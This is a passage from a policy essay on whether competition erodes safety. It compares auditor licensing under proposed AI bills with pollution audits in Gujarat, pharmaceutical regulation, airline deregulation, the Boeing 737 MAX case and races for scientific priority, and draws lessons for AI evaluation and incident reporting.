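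The license could help more than certification did in Gujarat. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved did not keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to report problems, even to clients that did not want to hear about them. But the bill defines "acceptable" as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to check than a pollution reading. The bill also orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent.

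Anthropic has proposed a weaker system in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

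Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The evidence from Gujarat supports Bullock's concern, since auditors there competed in this way despite stricter entry rules than Anthropic's draft would impose. The draft also falls short of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Anthropic asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, but the change it specified was to the section that would override state laws.

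Neither bill's rules for hiring evaluators go as far as the Gujarat experiment. With about five companies to review, Commerce could assign licensed verifiers at random and pay them from fees it charges the companies. The FRONTIER Act already has Commerce collect fees from large developers to run a public register.

### Why AI evaluators might behave differently

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* counts the competitive incentives of specialist verifiers among the bill's strengths. Competition has improved judgment in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings, which became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite evidence that competition has positive effects among equity analysts, who predict how company shares will perform. The investors who use these predictions pay for them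 indirectly and soon find out who was right. A bond, by contrast, may be rated 10 or 20 years before the debt is due.

AI evaluations have some features of both markets. Outside researchers can test a released model within days, and an evaluator that missed an obvious danger could lose its reputation quickly. Reputation is a weaker check for models that companies use only internally and for catastrophes that are unlikely in any given year, because a lenient evaluator could go a long time without being proved wrong.

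The analogy would also fail if AI companies wanted strict evaluations. A driver gains almost nothing from learning that their car pollutes, but an AI company may want to know whether its model can escape its controls, because the company could be the first to be harmed. Insurers or large customers might also reject reports from evaluators they don't trust. These incentives are weaker when outsiders would bear most of the harm, and a company that wants accurate results for itself may still prefer to publish a milder report.

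Leniency may be harder to detect in AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same smokestack again. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Two honest evaluators could disagree about the same model because one tried harder to make it misbehave. A regulator could still look for a pattern of leniency by randomly assigning some evaluators and comparing their findings with those of evaluators the companies hired to test the same models.

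## Competition and safety in medicines

Medicines are one of the closest comparisons for AI because drug companies race one another to market, and a rushed drug can injure or kill people. Unlike a New York driver, who can look for a lenient garage, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince a single regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. They ask why companies don't race to the bottom on safety in every industry where reaching the market early is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals. They answer that companies in established industries bear more of the consequences when their products fail. Government regulation, the industry's own rules, liability and market forces together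 raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers accept.

Askell and colleagues call this the most plausible explanation, but they don't test it. In a footnote, they mention two alternatives: building a big lead may not be the best strategy in a technology race, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive. If drug companies are careful because of regulation and liability, AI companies that face little of either could behave much worse, but if drug companies are careful for some other reason, AI companies might be careful too.

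Market forces protect customers only if customers can tell which products are dangerous. Patients can't run their own trials, and Askell and colleagues expect most users of advanced AI to have a similar problem. Lawsuits and a bad reputation can punish a company even if its customers didn't know about the danger in advance, but only after people have been harmed and someone has traced the harm to the product.

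### How much drug makers gain by being first

Races between drug companies are often close. RAPS's *Competition Quickly Follows First in Class* describes a Tufts University study of 40 drug classes, groups of drugs that work in a similar way. In classes whose first drug won approval between 2005 and 2011, half of the second drugs followed within 2.3 years. In 73% of those classes, when the first drug won approval, at least one competitor was already in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials before approval. Joseph DiMasi of Tufts called drug development a "highly risky competitive race," according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market*.

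The consulting firm McKinsey analyzed 492 drug launches between 1986 and 2012 and found that being first to market gave only a weak advantage on average. The advantage often disappeared when the lead was short or the first company was small. However, McKinsey included only drugs with more than $100 million in annual sales. This leaves out late arrivals that sold poorly, so the true advantage may be larger.

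Biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made from living cells, give a moderate advantage to the first company to launch. HMP Global Learning Network's *How Timing Shapes Biosimilar Success* puts this advantage at 9 to 12 percentage points of market share, with each point worth about $5 million a year. Some companies pursue it by launching before they have settled complex patent disputes. But if two companies split a market by that margin, the first would have only about 55%, the share at which the firms in Choi and colleagues' AI model preferred to wait.

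Drug companies may avoid a race to the bottom partly because being first to market brings only a modest advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could also be modest in AI, since companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

### How approval before sale changes the payoff to haste

Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused malformations in babies between 1958 and 1962. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* gives it as an example of what can happen when regulation doesn't require companies to show adequately, during development, that a drug is safe. Lawsuits and lost sales could punish the makers of such a drug only after the babies were born.

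Requiring a regulator's approval before a drug can be sold makes rushing a trial less profitable. Suppose a drug will earn $1.2 billion if it reaches the market first and $1 billion if it arrives second, and a company can be first only by running a weaker trial. If the company can sell the drug without approval, the weaker trial earns it an extra $200 million, minus whatever it expects to lose later from lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

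Now suppose that a regulator approves 90% of drugs with strong trials and 60% of drugs with weak ones. The careful company expects to earn 0.9 × $1 billion = $900 million, and the hasty one expects to earn 0.6 × $1.2 billion = $720 million. The hasty company would expect to earn more than the careful one only if its weak trial had more than a 75% chance of approval. The regulator can therefore remove the incentive to rush without catching every bad drug, as long as weak evidence lowers the chance of approval enough.

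Approval also sets a minimum standard, because a rival can't win by selling a drug that the regulator has rejected. It also requires experts to assess the trial data, which solves much of the problem that patients can't judge a drug for themselves.

But the regulator can judge only what the trials measure. *Pull me – push you?*, an article on how companies and nonprofit partnerships fund drug research, argues that racing may make trials shorter than they should be, which could hide problems that appear only after long use. It also cites evidence that companies have favored drugs for late-stage cancers over those for early-stage cancers, because trials can show sooner that a late-stage drug extends life. A race could therefore affect which drugs companies develop, even if every approved drug were safe.

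### Does rivalry make new drugs less safe?

There is little direct evidence on whether competition makes drug companies run worse trials or sell more dangerous drugs. Most available studies examine related questions, such as what companies do when they fall behind and whether faster development is riskier.

In 2012, the FDA began designating some drugs as "breakthrough therapies" when early evidence showed a substantial improvement over existing treatments. When one drug receives this designation, its competitors suddenly fall further behind. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh tracked competing drugs in phase II, the middle stage of trials. After a rival received the designation, these drugs became more likely to continue to phase III in markets with few competing projects, but less likely to do so in crowded markets.

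In the Armstrong model of an AI race, developers who know they are weak take the most risk. Drug companies that fall behind in a crowded market often drop out instead, which the teams in that model can't do. Phase III trials are expensive, so a company with a poor chance of winning saves money by quitting. But Garfinkel and Hammoudeh didn't measure safety, so they can't rule out that some of the companies that continued neglected it.

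The breakthrough program also provides evidence on the trade-off between safety and speed. Companies in the program receive intensive advice from senior FDA officials on how to design their trials, but the FDA requires the same level of evidence as for any other drug. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, by Chandra, Kao and colleagues, compared breakthrough drugs with similar drugs, using data on 396 drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2018. It found that the program shortened the last stage of development by 24%, or roughly ten months for a typical breakthrough drug, with no difference in the rate of reported side effects per patient. The time savings seemed to come from simpler trials, not smaller ones.

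This result suggests that developers can sometimes go faster without giving up safety, at least when a regulator helps them plan. But the study counted side effects only in the first three to five months after approval, so it would miss harms that take years to appear. One of its four authors also worked for the FDA.

Haste did lead to worse results when companies tried to replace failed drugs. Manuel Hermosilla's *Rushed Innovation* (2021) studied large drug companies after one of their drugs failed in phase III. In the following year, these companies bought the rights to develop about twice as many drugs from other firms as usual. The drugs they bought in a rush were about 10% less likely to reach the market than drugs they bought under normal conditions (Hermosilla, *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development*, ACRP, 2020). The pressure came from gaps in the companies'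 own product lines, so the study doesn't measure the effect of rivalry. When these purchases failed, much of the loss fell on the companies themselves, because the drugs never went on sale.

### Competition and hidden trial results

Competition has a clearer effect on whether companies publish their trial results. Since 2007, US law has required companies to post the results of most trials on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Companies need approval to sell a drug, but failing to post results doesn't keep it off the market.

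Patel (2021) found that sponsors report fewer than half of trials on time and never report nearly a third. He describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A company benefits from reading its rivals' results but may lose by publishing its own, and weak enforcement means it risks little by withholding them. HEC Paris' *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation* gives a higher figure for late reporting, 83%, from research by Vedran Capkun and Yin Wang. Capkun and Wang also found that companies disclose less when competition is more intense, unless they are ahead of their rivals.

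In *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, Kao (2022) tested whether competition causes companies to leave trial results unreported. Using trials that began between 2007 and 2019, she looked at what companies did after the FDA approved an important rival drug for the same disease. Nobody knows exactly when an approval will come, so each one works somewhat like a natural experiment. After a rival's approval, companies were 13% less likely to report their results, a figure that also appears in the version published in 2025, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*. Competition reduced reporting more in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, which fits a commercial motive.

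Kao found little evidence that companies reported less simply because competition led them to develop worse drugs, with less worth reporting. Competition barely changed the kinds of projects companies pursued, and it reduced reporting for strong and weak projects alike. But it did make companies less likely to design trials that would produce information useful to rivals, so competition may also affect what can be learned from the trials.

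The painkiller Vioxx shows how such secrecy can harm patients. Merck, which made the drug, had trial results showing a higher risk of heart attacks years before it withdrew Vioxx in 2004, according to Kao. It withheld them because it feared an unfavorable comparison with Pfizer's competing drug, Celebrex. By the time of the withdrawal, 80 million patients had used Vioxx. Merck's valuable reputation and the prospect of lawsuits were not enough to make it publish the results promptly.

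Companies that do report can still mislead. Rathee, Malik and Salandra (2025) found in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* that companies under intense competition changed the stated objectives of their trials more extensively. Changing an objective after seeing the data can make a failed trial look like a success. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, a company that can choose among 20 independent measures afterward has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success.

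The same companies reported their results sooner, possibly to signal their dominance to competitors, according to a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Kao, by contrast, found that companies in competitive markets were more likely to delay reporting. The two studies' findings on timing conflict, but both suggest that competition makes the public record less reliable.

### Approvals just before a deadline

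A minimum safety standard works only if the regulator has time to enforce it. In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies so that it could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to decide on 90% of applications within 12 months, or within six months for high-priority drugs. It risked losing the money if it missed these targets. In 1997, Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months. A company unhappy with the pace couldn't take its fees to another regulator, as it could in Europe, but the FDA still had a financial reason to hurry.

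Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that the drugs approved just before a deadline had much higher odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and much higher odds of later needing a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning. The estimates were very imprecise. If 5% of drugs approved at other times later needed a black-box warning, the estimated odds ratio of 4.4 would imply a rate of about 19% for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a confidence interval from 6% to 52%.

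CTV News reported that the FDA immediately challenged the findings with its own statistics. In those statistics, drugs approved just before the deadline had somewhat more withdrawals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," and pointed out that the agency could always reject a doubtful drug. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them.

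*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. The table compares the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. The 2012 intervals are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later safety problem | 2008 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
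| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |

The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. For high-priority drugs, approval became about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. When Congress moved the main deadline from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved too.

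It is less certain that haste caused the safety problems. The FDA may approve obviously good drugs early, leaving the difficult ones until the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs that were similar in ways such as priority and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other differences. The comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too.

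They suspect that the FDA, to meet its deadlines, rushed the end of its reviews, when it consults outside advisers and writes the warnings on the label. FDA staff had complained of this in a 2003 survey, and drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Such rushing may be why the deadlines appear more harmful than the breakthrough program, which gave companies more of the FDA's attention. But the studies also measured different harms, and a drug can be withdrawn years after the period that Chandra and colleagues examined.

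The deadline studies suggest that time pressure on a regulator can weaken safety checks, but they provide no evidence that competition between drug companies causes that pressure. The FDA faces a deadline for each drug whether or not other companies are racing to develop a similar one.

### Generic drugs

When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generic versions of it. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 sped up approval of these generics to increase competition and lower prices. Companies that make the same generic have little to compete on except price. Buyers can easily compare prices but can't see whether a factory cleans its equipment or tests its ingredients properly.

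Suppose several companies each spend $4.00 to make 100 tablets, including $0.60 on quality control. If one company cuts its quality control to $0.10, it can charge $3.60 and still make a profit. Buyers see the same drug at a lower price, so they switch. The other companies must then make similar cuts, accept losses or leave the market.

Recall data are consistent with this account. A study of 939 recalls at 64 companies over 12 years, as reported by the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, found that generic drug companies facing more competition had more recalls for manufacturing defects that could harm patients. This evidence bears more directly on competition than the deadline studies do. However, markets with many competitors may also have older drugs and factories, and recalls count only the defects that someone found.

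Drug shortages are evidence of the same weakness. An FDA-led task force reported in 2019 that manufacturing or quality problems caused 62% of the 163 drug shortages that began between 2013 and 2017. One root cause it listed was that the market does not reward manufacturers for better quality systems. A factory that saves money on maintenance may keep its customers until it has to shut down, and patients then lose their supply.

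In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (2025), In Joon Noh and colleagues compared generics made in India with equivalent generics made in the United States. Reports of severe side effects, including hospitalization and death, were 54% higher for the Indian drugs. The difference came mainly from older generics, whose makers have usually faced price competition the longest. This fits the theory, but the study compared countries, not levels of competition, so differences in oversight could also explain it. The FDA often gave foreign factories weeks of notice before inspections, while it inspected American factories without warning. In May 2025, it said it would make more surprise inspections abroad.

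Competition seems to do more damage among generics than among new drugs. Both need FDA approval, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. For a new drug, the FDA examines the trial evidence before the company can earn anything from the drug. A generic company can let its manufacturing quality decline after approval, when inspections are occasional and buyers can't detect the decline. Generic companies also compete mainly on price rather than speed, which could explain part of the difference.

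The hidden trial results are a better test of how much enforcement matters, because the same companies also submit new drugs for approval and face the same competition when they do. They can't sell a drug without satisfying the FDA, but they risk little by not reporting results to the registry, and competition has made them less likely to report. AI developers can also change a model after its release, so a single check beforehand would leave them free to make it less safe later, as generic drug makers can with their products.

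## Competition and safety in aviation

Airline passengers, like buyers of generic drugs, can easily compare prices but can't see whether a company maintains its equipment properly. Until 1978, this mattered less in the United States, because the Civil Aeronautics Board limited fare competition and airlines competed on service. Congress then deregulated the industry over about five years. Fares fell, new airlines entered, and many people feared that airlines would spend less on maintenance and training.

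The safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stayed in force throughout deregulation. Deregulation is therefore a test of how stronger price competition affects safety when minimum safety standards are already in place.

### Accident rates after deregulation

Flying became safer after deregulation by every measure in the table. The figures per departure and per boarding come from Oster (2012) and cover the established airlines. The risk per flight comes from *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), which reports an estimate for domestic jet flights from a study by Barnett and Higgins.

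| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.46 (1970–78) | 0.22 (1979–85) |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.42 (1970–78) | 0.30 (1979–85) |
| Passenger's risk of dying on a flight | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) |

Accident rates had already been falling for decades, so these figures don't show that competition made flying safer. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that accidents per departure fell by about 8% a year in the 1970s. At that pace, the rate would have roughly halved in eight years even without deregulation, and the midpoints of the two periods Oster compares are eight years apart.

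A better test of deregulation's effect is whether accident rates fell more slowly than they would have without it. Rose fitted a trend to the rates from 1955 to 1977 and found that later rates stayed close to it, although those from 1987 to 1990 were slightly higher. Savage repeated Rose's regression with data through 1996 and also found no change in the trend. But when he projected the trend from 1960 to 1978 forward, he found that the actual rate had leveled off and ended up well above the projection.

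The starting year may explain some of this difference. Accident rates barely improved in the 1950s, then fell quickly as airlines adopted jets and air traffic control improved, so a trend that starts in 1960 predicts a steeper decline. Savage doubts that deregulation caused the later slowdown. Airlines in 1996 were still flying many of the same kinds of jets as in 1980, but cheaper fuel would have given them a reason to keep those jets even if regulation had continued.

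The causes of accidents provide a more specific test of whether airlines skimped on maintenance. If they had, equipment failures should have caused a larger share of accidents. But Rose reports that accidents starting with an equipment failure fell by 71% after deregulation, compared with 54% for all accidents. She also describes a study of the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines, which found that airlines waited longer between shop visits after deregulation but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the earlier maintenance may therefore have done little for safety.

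The evidence on new airlines is less reassuring. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. However, only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, one each, so chance could account for much of the gap. Savage describes another study that compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones on maintenance spending, inspections, near collisions and accidents, and did not show that the new airlines were less safe.

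Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year, at a time when crashes killed about 110 passengers annually. He also estimates that it saved 200 to 300 lives a year, because lower fares persuaded people to fly instead of drive. Competition can make a product slightly more dangerous and still save lives if the product replaces a more dangerous one.

### Airline profits and accidents

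Competition could also weaken safety by leaving airlines with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tests the link between profits and safety using data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compares each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) with its accident rate the following year, accounting for other influences on risk such as flight length and Alaska's harsh conditions.

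A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% fewer accidents to about 1% more. But the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so the link is unlikely to exist only because good managers make airlines both more profitable and safer.

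The effect appeared mainly in smaller airlines. For the smallest group, the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents, while the largest group showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare for the data to prove that the groups differ, but Rose found a much clearer version of the same pattern in reports of less serious incidents. She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, and that the FAA may watch them more closely. Her data did not include commuter airlines, which are smaller still and could be even more sensitive to financial pressure.

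Rose's estimates imply that accidents would rise by about 5% if competition cut every airline's margin by five percentage points. That increase matters, but it is small compared with the drop in the accident rate, which halved over the same period.

BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It suggests that the relationship is more complicated, since airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. One possible reason is that an airline just short of its profit target has the most to gain from a small saving on safety. Similarly, in the Armstrong model of an AI race, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more risk if its lead is small.

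### What a crash costs the company

Even without regulation, airlines might take care because a crash would drive customers away. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but airlines can't insure against losing passengers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that crashes had little or no effect on demand before deregulation, and only weak signs of an effect afterward. Airlines' shares lost value after a crash, but the loss was small compared with the total cost of the crash to society.

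Fatal crashes can also cost aircraft manufacturers money. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer's shareholders lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss, so part of the penalty seems to have come from the market.

That penalty is probably too small to make manufacturers careful enough on its own. Suppose a design change would reduce the chance of such a crash by 10 percentage points, saving shareholders an expected $2.1 million. If the crash would kill 100 people, and society values preventing each death at $2 million, the change is worth $20 million to society. A manufacturer that considered only its shareholders would reject the change if it cost $5 million.

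Savage observes in a later book chapter that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality they offer. He attributes this to market failures. An airline could in principle win customers by offering extra safety, but passengers who can't tell which of two airlines is safer have no safety reason to pay more for either.

### How Boeing came to update the 737

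The clearest case of competition harming aviation safety involves a manufacturer, Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice within five months. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports on an 18-month investigation of the aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan," according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

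In December 2010, Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines intended to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on its own 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft, which might arrive toward the end of the decade.

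American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive told Boeing that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing quickly changed its plans and offered the 737 MAX, an update of a design that regulators had first certified in 1967. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 with new engines would cost Boeing about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion to develop a new aircraft. American split its order between the two manufacturers in July.

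The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise too far in some conditions, which could cause a stall. To counter this tendency, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

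Boeing also wanted to spare pilots of the previous 737 from having to train in a simulator. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option to buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

This goal affected what Boeing told the FAA. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact." Managers also rejected a backup method of estimating airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission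 to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

### Two crashes and a grounding

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure based its account of the crashes on Indonesia's final accident report and Ethiopia's interim one. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

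Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic." FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the test.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at nearly $19 billion. Chalk found a far smaller loss of $21.3 million, but that figure measures lost share value rather than the company's costs. Much of the difference comes from the grounding, which stopped airlines from flying the aircraft whether or not passengers would have boarded it.

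Even a $19 billion penalty may not deter a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Suppose Boeing had compared that cost only with the discounts it would have owed Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training. Avoiding the requirement would have been profitable unless it raised the chance of disaster by more than about one to two percentage points. The committee's findings do not show that Boeing made this calculation, but managers who believed that pilots could easily handle a malfunction would have thought the risk much smaller than that.

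### How much was competition to blame?

Competition influenced which aircraft Boeing built and when. Albaugh preferred a new design until Boeing was about to lose American Airlines as an exclusive customer. The committee also found that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. In 2012, for example, Boeing removed 2,000 hours from its plans for testing the aircraft's electronics.

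Still, this was not a race to the bottom as defined here, because Airbus had put pressure on Boeing by offering a more efficient aircraft, not by lowering its safety standards. The case shows that competition can lead one company to take risks with safety, which is a problem even if its rivals do nothing similar.

Boeing's management also made choices that competition did not force on it. Boeing could have updated the old design and still connected MCAS to both sensors, as it agreed to do after the crashes. The company was not short of money. According to the economist William Lazonick, it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019. Current and former employees told the committee that Boeing had begun to put finances ahead of engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, long before Airbus launched the A320neo. A new aircraft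 might not have been safer. Boeing's 787 was a much newer design, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery fires.

Oversight also failed. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, which gave those employees a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they felt "undue pressure." At least four of the employees doing this work knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

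About six weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Competition with Airbus might explain why Boeing wanted to avoid a grounding, but it is a poor explanation for the FAA's decision. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the original certification complied with the rules. If that is true, the rules were inadequate.

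### The supports of aviation safety, and their AI equivalents

Despite these failures, a passenger on a US airline now has less than a 1 in 98 million chance of dying, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Certification, accident investigation and incident reporting help keep flying safe, and the United States had all three before it deregulated fares. It began certifying aircraft and investigating accidents under a 1926 law, and set up a national system for confidential incident reports in 1976, after a fatal crash near Washington in 1974. AI developers, by contrast, are already competing intensely while governments are still deciding what rules to impose.

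Aviation also benefits from how visible its failures are. Rose trusted accident data more than incident data because a crash is hard to hide. Crashes also attract attention. Savage cites a comparison of six causes of death in which aviation received far more front-page coverage in the *New York Times*, relative to its risk, than any other. An AI failure can be much harder to notice. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, nobody may connect the resulting deaths, and only a company's staff may know about a failure inside its own systems. An AI catastrophe would be visible, but aviation has learned from many crashes that were terrible for those aboard without threatening society as a whole.

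Independent investigators draw lessons from those crashes for the whole industry. They can compare the company's account with flight recordings, wreckage and maintenance logs. AI investigators would need similar access to a developer's models, logs and staff, and even then they might struggle to explain a model's behavior. Even a good investigation achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In its 2014 report on the 787's battery fires, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight. The House committee later found the same kinds of problems in the 737 MAX program.

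Incident reports can reveal a danger before anyone dies. Aviation workers can report problems anonymously and without punishment, and safety scientists look for patterns in the combined data. The Lion Air crash shows what can happen when a report omits an important detail. MCAS had malfunctioned on the same aircraft the day before, and the pilots survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the system. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but didn't mention cutting the power, so the next crew didn't know about it.

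AI companies could pool reports of near misses in the same way. But competition makes drug companies less willing to publish trial results, and AI companies might hide incidents that could embarrass them or help a rival. Reporting also tends to be weakest where it is hardest to check. In Rose's data, airlines reported only 1% to 5% as many incidents on international flights as she would have expected if the flights had been domestic, probably in part because the FAA had more trouble noticing unreported incidents abroad.

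A manufacturer cannot sell an aircraft until the regulator has certified it. The licensed verifiers in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be the closest equivalent for AI. A company can weaken certification by presenting a product as an update, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous model, but the FAA approved the aircraft as an amendment to the existing design. The FAA also exempted it from installing a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, partly because Boeing argued it would cost too much. AI developers often release new models as updates to earlier ones, so a regulator that examined only the listed changes could miss a new danger.

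Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) drew on interviews with experts across the aviation industry. It found little sign that companies were racing to the bottom as they adopted AI, and some signs of a slow race to the top. Gupta's (2020) summary of the research describes the advantages of starting with less critical uses, such as planning routes and predicting when parts will need maintenance, before letting AI control a flight. The interviews took place before the current competition between frontier AI companies, but they suggest that developers can be patient with AI when they must meet aviation's safety standards to sell it.

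## Racing to be first in science and in experiments

Scientists working on the same discovery compete for priority, the credit for publishing it first. Only one team can win it, whereas an aircraft maker that loses one order can compete for the next.

Races to publish first resemble AI races more closely than competition between states for factories does. A scientist's work loses some of its value when a rival publishes first, just as an AI company's new model would be worth less if a rival had released a better one the week before. But when a state loses a new factory to its neighbor, the factories it already has are worth as much as before. Repeating an experiment or running more safety tests also gives rivals a chance to finish first, whereas a state can pass a strict pollution law as quickly as a lax one. Drug companies face the same pressure, but a regulator checks their work before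 they can sell it.

### When to stop improving a project

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this pressure in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In their model, two scientists work on the same project without seeing each other's progress. Each decides how long to spend improving the project before publishing. Extra time improves the work by smaller and smaller amounts, and it raises the chance that the rival will publish first. A scientist stops when the improvement from waiting longer no longer makes up for the added risk of losing.

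Both scientists would do better if both took longer, because neither gains an advantage when both rush. The result therefore fits the definition of a race to the bottom, even though neither scientist can see how careful the other is.

The model also predicts that the most important projects will have the lowest quality. A protein that could lead to a new drug would bring scientists more recognition than an obscure one, so they invest more in trying to start work on it. They therefore expect more competition and spend less time on the project.

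### What the Protein Data Bank shows

In most fields, nobody can objectively measure how well a scientist carried out a project. Structural biology is an exception, because journals require scientists to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018.

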